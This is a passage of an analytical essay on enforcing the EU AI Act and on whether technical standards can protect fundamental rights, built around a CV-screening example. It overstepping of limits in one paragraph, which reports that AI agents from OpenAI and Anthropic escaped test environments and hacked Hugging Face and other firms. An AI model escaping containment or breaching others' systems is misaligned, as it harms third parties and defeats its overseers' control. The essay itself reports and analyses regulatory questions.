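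Smuha and Yeung connect the case to a wider criticism of auditing. Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits tend to test a firm's internal systems rather than the quality of what it sells. Andrew Hopkins, who studies industrial disasters, makes a related point about the "safety case", in which the operator of a hazardous plant sets out how it controls the dangers. He writes that without scrutiny by an independent regulator, a safety case "may not be worth the ...". He wants inspectors to check on site whether the promised controls work.

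Auditors who rely on paperwork can also discount evidence from people who have no documents. Smuha and Yeung cite a 2012 study of oil palm plantations in Indonesia, in which Laura Silva-Castañeda found that auditors treated the company's documents as the ultimate proof. Villagers who disputed the company's account could point to markers on the land, but the auditors regarded their lack of documents as a lack of evidence. A rejected job applicant could face the same difficulty if all the records belong to the provider and the employer.

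But PIP complicates the argument for more outside certification, which Smuha and Yeung made in their 2021 response to the proposal. PIP had an outside certifier, and the certifier failed. PIP also paid the certifier's fees, which gave the certifier a reason not to be too demanding. The American toy rules differ in requiring the laboratory to test the toy. The two examples support independent testing of the product much better than they support outside certification in general.

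The Act's rules for notified bodies partly address this. Under Annex VII, a notified body that is not satisfied with a provider's tests must carry out adequate tests itself, and it can get access to the training data. PIP's auditors had no comparable duty to test. These rules make no difference for the CV-screening tool, though, because no notified body is involved.

Software is in some ways easier to test than toys or implants. Every copy of a given version is the same, whereas PIP could show auditors one gel and sell another. A tester could give the CV-screening tool thousands of pairs of applications that are identical except for a male or female name, and compare the scores. But while a laboratory can measure the phthalates in a doll without knowing which child will own it, a hiring tool that treats men and women alike in one set of applications may do worse with another employer's applicants,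 after an update, or when a manager sets a different cut-off score. A single test before sale would therefore catch crude discrimination but miss some other cases.

### Who can enforce the Act now

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name its authorities. Governments can create a new body, as Spain did with its dedicated AI agency, or use an existing one, as Italy did when it gave market surveillance to its National Cybersecurity Agency. In July 2026 the European Union cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

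The Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Omnibus extended the Office's role to many AI systems built on such models, if the same company or group develops both the model and the system. The Office's role also covers AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would supervise a recruitment tool that OpenAI sold based on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a similar tool that our French start-up built on OpenAI's model. In both cases, the Belgian employer would answer to a national authority. National authorities also remain responsible for several sensitive areas, such as systems for the courts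 and critical infrastructure.

The AI Office can act on the systems it supervises, either on its own initiative or after an Article 85 complaint. It can enter business premises, question staff and order a company to explain its system. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. The Office must tell a national authority that asks it to look into a system within four months whether it will act. These powers go beyond the reactive oversight that Smuha and Yeung describe, but the Office still acts mainly after a system is on sale. If a system it supervises needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly.

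The first major test concerns models, not high-risk systems. Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and three other firms. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions but could open the investigations before the end of the month.

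The Commission learned of the problem from the companies' own disclosures, so the case is little evidence of whether it could have found the problem unaided. The Act may not even apply. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the AI Office would have no power under the Act to punish a company that accidentally released an agent onto other firms' computers during testing.

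## Can technical standards protect fundamental rights?

Under Article 9, our French start-up must decide for itself how much risk of unfairness to applicants is acceptable before it can sell its CV-screening tool. It has to consider foreseeable misuse by employers as well as the intended use, and test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. The Act does not specify those thresholds.

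### What is an acceptable risk to a right?

Article 3 defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Engineers have long assessed risk this way. If a lift door closes on someone once in a million trips and usually causes a bruise, the manufacturer can decide whether a better sensor is worth its price.

Smuha and Yeung question how this method can be applied to rights. They ask what a "risk to fundamental rights" is and how anyone would assess it, how a software firm can judge which level of risk is acceptable, and what counts as a "risk management system" that satisfies Article 9. The CV-screening tool shows why the first question is hard. A rejected applicant may have suffered discrimination or may simply have been less qualified, and the start-up cannot count the harms until someone has decided which rejections were discriminatory.

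Article 9(3) is ambiguous about risks that neither design nor information can reduce, and this matters for technology that does not work. Suppose a company builds an AI lie detector for border guards, a use that Annex III lists as high-risk. If no bodily sign reliably reveals a lie, no redesign will stop the machine from flagging honest travellers as liars. Read literally, Article 9(3) lets the company leave this risk out of its assessment, whereas the reading that Smuha and Yeung prefer would keep the machine off the market if the risk were unacceptable. The literal reading oddly requires a provider to consider fewer risks the less its technology can be fixed, but the wording gives that reading some support.

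### How a voluntary standard becomes the rule

Providers will want to know what is enough to satisfy such vague terms. Under the GDPR, public data protection authorities publish guidance on this, usually after consulting on a draft. The Commission can issue guidelines on the AI Act too, but Smuha and Yeung expect providers to rely mainly on harmonised standards.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows them gets the presumption of conformity, so anyone who thinks its system breaks the rules must prove it. A provider that devises its own method has to show that the method satisfies the Act, and risks a fine if the authority disagrees. Smuha and Yeung therefore think the standards are "likely to become binding de facto" and will determine how much protection people get.

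Smuha and Yeung present following a standard as an alternative to self-assessment, which is a little misleading, because someone still has to check whether the standard has been met. The start-up would normally follow the standards and then do that check itself.

The Digital Omnibus supports their prediction. Its preamble lists the "delayed preparation of standards" among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected, and the European Union postponed the binding high-risk duties partly because these voluntary standards were not ready.

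### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Once a draft is ready, it goes out for public comment, and the national bodies then vote on it.

Smuha and Yeung call standard-setting highly political, although it looks technical. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, made a similar point when opening an inquiry into the AI standards in September 2025, saying that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting safety and rights.

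The complaint behind the inquiry came from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which argued that a few large companies dominate the process. Smuha and Yeung share this worry, because large firms can afford to send staff to meetings and have an interest in standards that suit their own products. The European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman cites a survey from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence because the "independents" could include consultants with industry clients. The Commission also has no official figures, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

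Smuha and Yeung say that civil society groups struggle to take part in standard-setting because the work is slow, costly and unfamiliar. However, the European trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. ANEC contributed to the first AI Act standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, but this has to cover their work on standards for all kinds of products. The European Commission admits that cost and a lack of expertise still limit such groups' participation. In October 2026 it proposed changes to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

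Involving more people would not necessarily bring in the right expertise. Smuha and Yeung note that most of the experts are engineers and computer scientists, who seldom know how courts decide whether an interference with a right is justified. They had seen this themselves when the Commission's expert group tested its checklist for trustworthy AI and most respondents were mystified when asked to consider their system's impact on fundamental rights. Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, now take part in the committee's work. That helps, but it is far from the "significant cadre of human rights lawyers" that Smuha and Yeung think the committees need.

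### Who can reject a standard

Neither Parliament nor the member states can veto a harmonised standard. They can object after the Official Journal has cited it, but the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, in a dispute over building materials, that it could interpret harmonised standards. Smuha and Yeung, relying on work by Martin Ebers, doubt that the Court would rule on a standard's validity or review its technical content.

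This leaves the Commission as the main check. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee, but they neither vote nor write the drafts. Still, the Commission does not simply approve what the standards bodies produce. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found several problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. The Commission also refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, as sufficient for the Act's rules on quality management, partly because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act.

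The European Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) finds no maladministration and describes the Commission's review as "meaningful" and "substantive", while suggesting ways to make the process more open. But the inquiry examined how the Commission supervises the work, and good supervision doesn't guarantee that a standard will protect people well.

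### Can the public read the standards for free?

Smuha and Yeung object that the standards "will not be publicly available" because copyright protects them and readers have to pay. A Court of Justice judgment from 5 March 2024, which they cite in a footnote, complicates this objection. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, but the Court ruled that it had to release them. The Court reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

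The case concerned the right to request documents from the European Commission. The Court did not abolish copyright in the standards or order the standards bodies to put them online. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but says a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal.

The Commission has now cited one AI Act standard, EN 18286, so anyone should be able to get it from the Commission without buying it. Shops still charge for it, as the listing in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* shows. The other AI Act standards will become available without charge only if the Commission cites them too.

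The Commission argues that the judgment does not cover drafts or meeting minutes. In an April 2026 letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had not decided whether the public has a right to see papers from the drafting process, such as minutes and lists of participants. This matters because outsiders have most influence while a standard is still a draft. A trade union, for example, can comment during the public enquiry but may never learn which company proposed the clause it dislikes.

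### Can anyone measure a risk to a right?

Smuha and Yeung's conceptual objection would apply even if better committees wrote the standards. People can observe and measure the dangers of chemicals or machinery, but fundamental rights are "in effect, political constructs". Whether somebody has violated a right depends on what it protects and on the circumstances. Under the EU Charter, a restriction on a right must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate.

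Suppose the police scan every face in a railway station. The probability that this interferes with every passenger's privacy is 100%. Whether it is lawful depends on whether the police have a good enough reason and whether something less intrusive would work. Using the same camera, with the same error rate, might be lawful during the search for a kidnapped child and unlawful the next day. A standard can't settle that by specifying an error rate, yet CENELEC's own rules require harmonised standards to contain "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods".

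Hiring software raises the same difficulty. Suppose the start-up tests its tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the tool recommends 200 of the men and 170 of the women for interview:

women's rate ÷ men's rate = 17% ÷ 20% = 0.85

As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the tool would pass. EU equality law has no such fixed number. If a practice puts women at a particular disadvantage, the employer must justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. The employer will struggle to do that if the gap arises because the tool marks down people who took parental leave, but may well succeed if it arises because the job requires a lorry licence, which more of the men hold. The test measures the gap, but somebody still has to find its cause and judge whether it is justified.

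Still, some standards do serve fundamental rights. The European standard on digital accessibility, EN 301 549, requires ordinary website text to contrast with its background by a ratio of at least 4.5 to 1. Anyone can measure that, and it helps people with poor eyesight use public services. The requirement works because experts could agree in advance on what these readers need, and meeting that need seldom harms anyone else. Smuha and Yeung's doubt that rights can "ever" be turned into measurable standards is therefore too sweeping, though it is much better justified where one person's right conflicts with another interest, as in policing and hiring.

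The law can also decide whether a risk is acceptable without putting a number on it. Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued this in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), drawing on negligence law and the rules for medical devices. In a negligence case, a court asks whether someone took reasonable precautions, given how likely and serious the harm was and how hard it would have been to avoid. Judges routinely do this for harms that nobody can measure precisely. But Fraser and Bello y Villarino also want regulators to give detailed guidance and affected people to have a say. Their approach therefore partly answers Smuha and Yeung, who object to providers making the judgment without such guidance or participation.

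Other scholars see a tension between product safety and rights. Product-safety law sets requirements before a product is sold, whereas courts that protect rights usually look at what happened to a particular person. In *The EU AI Act: Between the Rock of Product Safety and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights* (2025), Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit describe the Act as caught between the two. Margot Kaminski (2026) instead calls the Act a "legal exoskeleton" around technical standards. If she is right, the quality of the standards matters even more, because inspections and fines that enforce weak standards can do little for people.

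### What the first standards contain

The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, sets out how a provider should organise its quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision 2026/2274. In *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es confirms that the Journal cited the standard and dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October.

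According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the standard mainly supports compliance with Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for the AI system itself, including those on risk, data, human oversight and accuracy. An auditor could use EN 18286 to check whether the start-up has a sound procedure for testing its tool and recording the results, but that wouldn't show whether the tool treats applicants fairly. The PIP case showed that an audit of a company's procedures can reveal little about its products.

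The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, will be a better test of Smuha and Yeung's prediction. The standards bodies sent out a draft for comment in May 2026, and its wording may change. As CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) explains, the draft adapts "product-safety-focused risk management" to the AI Act. It gives providers a procedure for finding hazards, estimating risks, controlling them and evaluating what remains. Providers must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

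This approach comes almost word for word from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. It makes sense there because no single level of risk could suit both a sticking plaster and a pacemaker. But a notified body reviews a pacemaker manufacturer's reasoning before patients receive the device, while no outsider does the same for a CV-screening tool.

Suppose two companies sell tools with the same ratio of 0.85 between women and men. One company accepts any ratio above 0.8, while the other requires at least 0.9. Unless the final standard limits which threshold they can choose, both could follow its procedure correctly, but only the second would have to improve its tool.

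The draft includes an annex on fundamental rights, about five pages long. One part covers how the protection of rights varies, and another covers how to set criteria for acceptable "interferences", a term from human rights law. The annex is clearly an attempt to bring legal reasoning into the procedure, but it is "informative", meaning that it offers guidance and adds no requirements. The free sample of the draft shows only the annex's headings, so members of the public have to obtain the full document to find out what advice providers will get on people's rights.

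Smuha and Yeung were right to doubt that the standards bodies would produce a measure of acceptable risk to rights, since the draft does not attempt one. They also expected the "real" standard-setting to take place inside those bodies, but the draft leaves the provider to decide how much risk is acceptable. This may be worse for the applicant, because a committee would at least have set one level for everybody, in a text that people could criticise.

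The Commission could still object. Under the checklist it plans to use for its final review, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. A threshold that each company picks for itself is hard to reconcile with either requirement. The Commission says that if it finds the finished standard inadequate, it will reconsider whether to write "common specifications" of its own. If it cites the standard with this approach unchanged, the start-up could be presumed to comply with Article 9, even though the start-up itself chose the acceptable level of risk.
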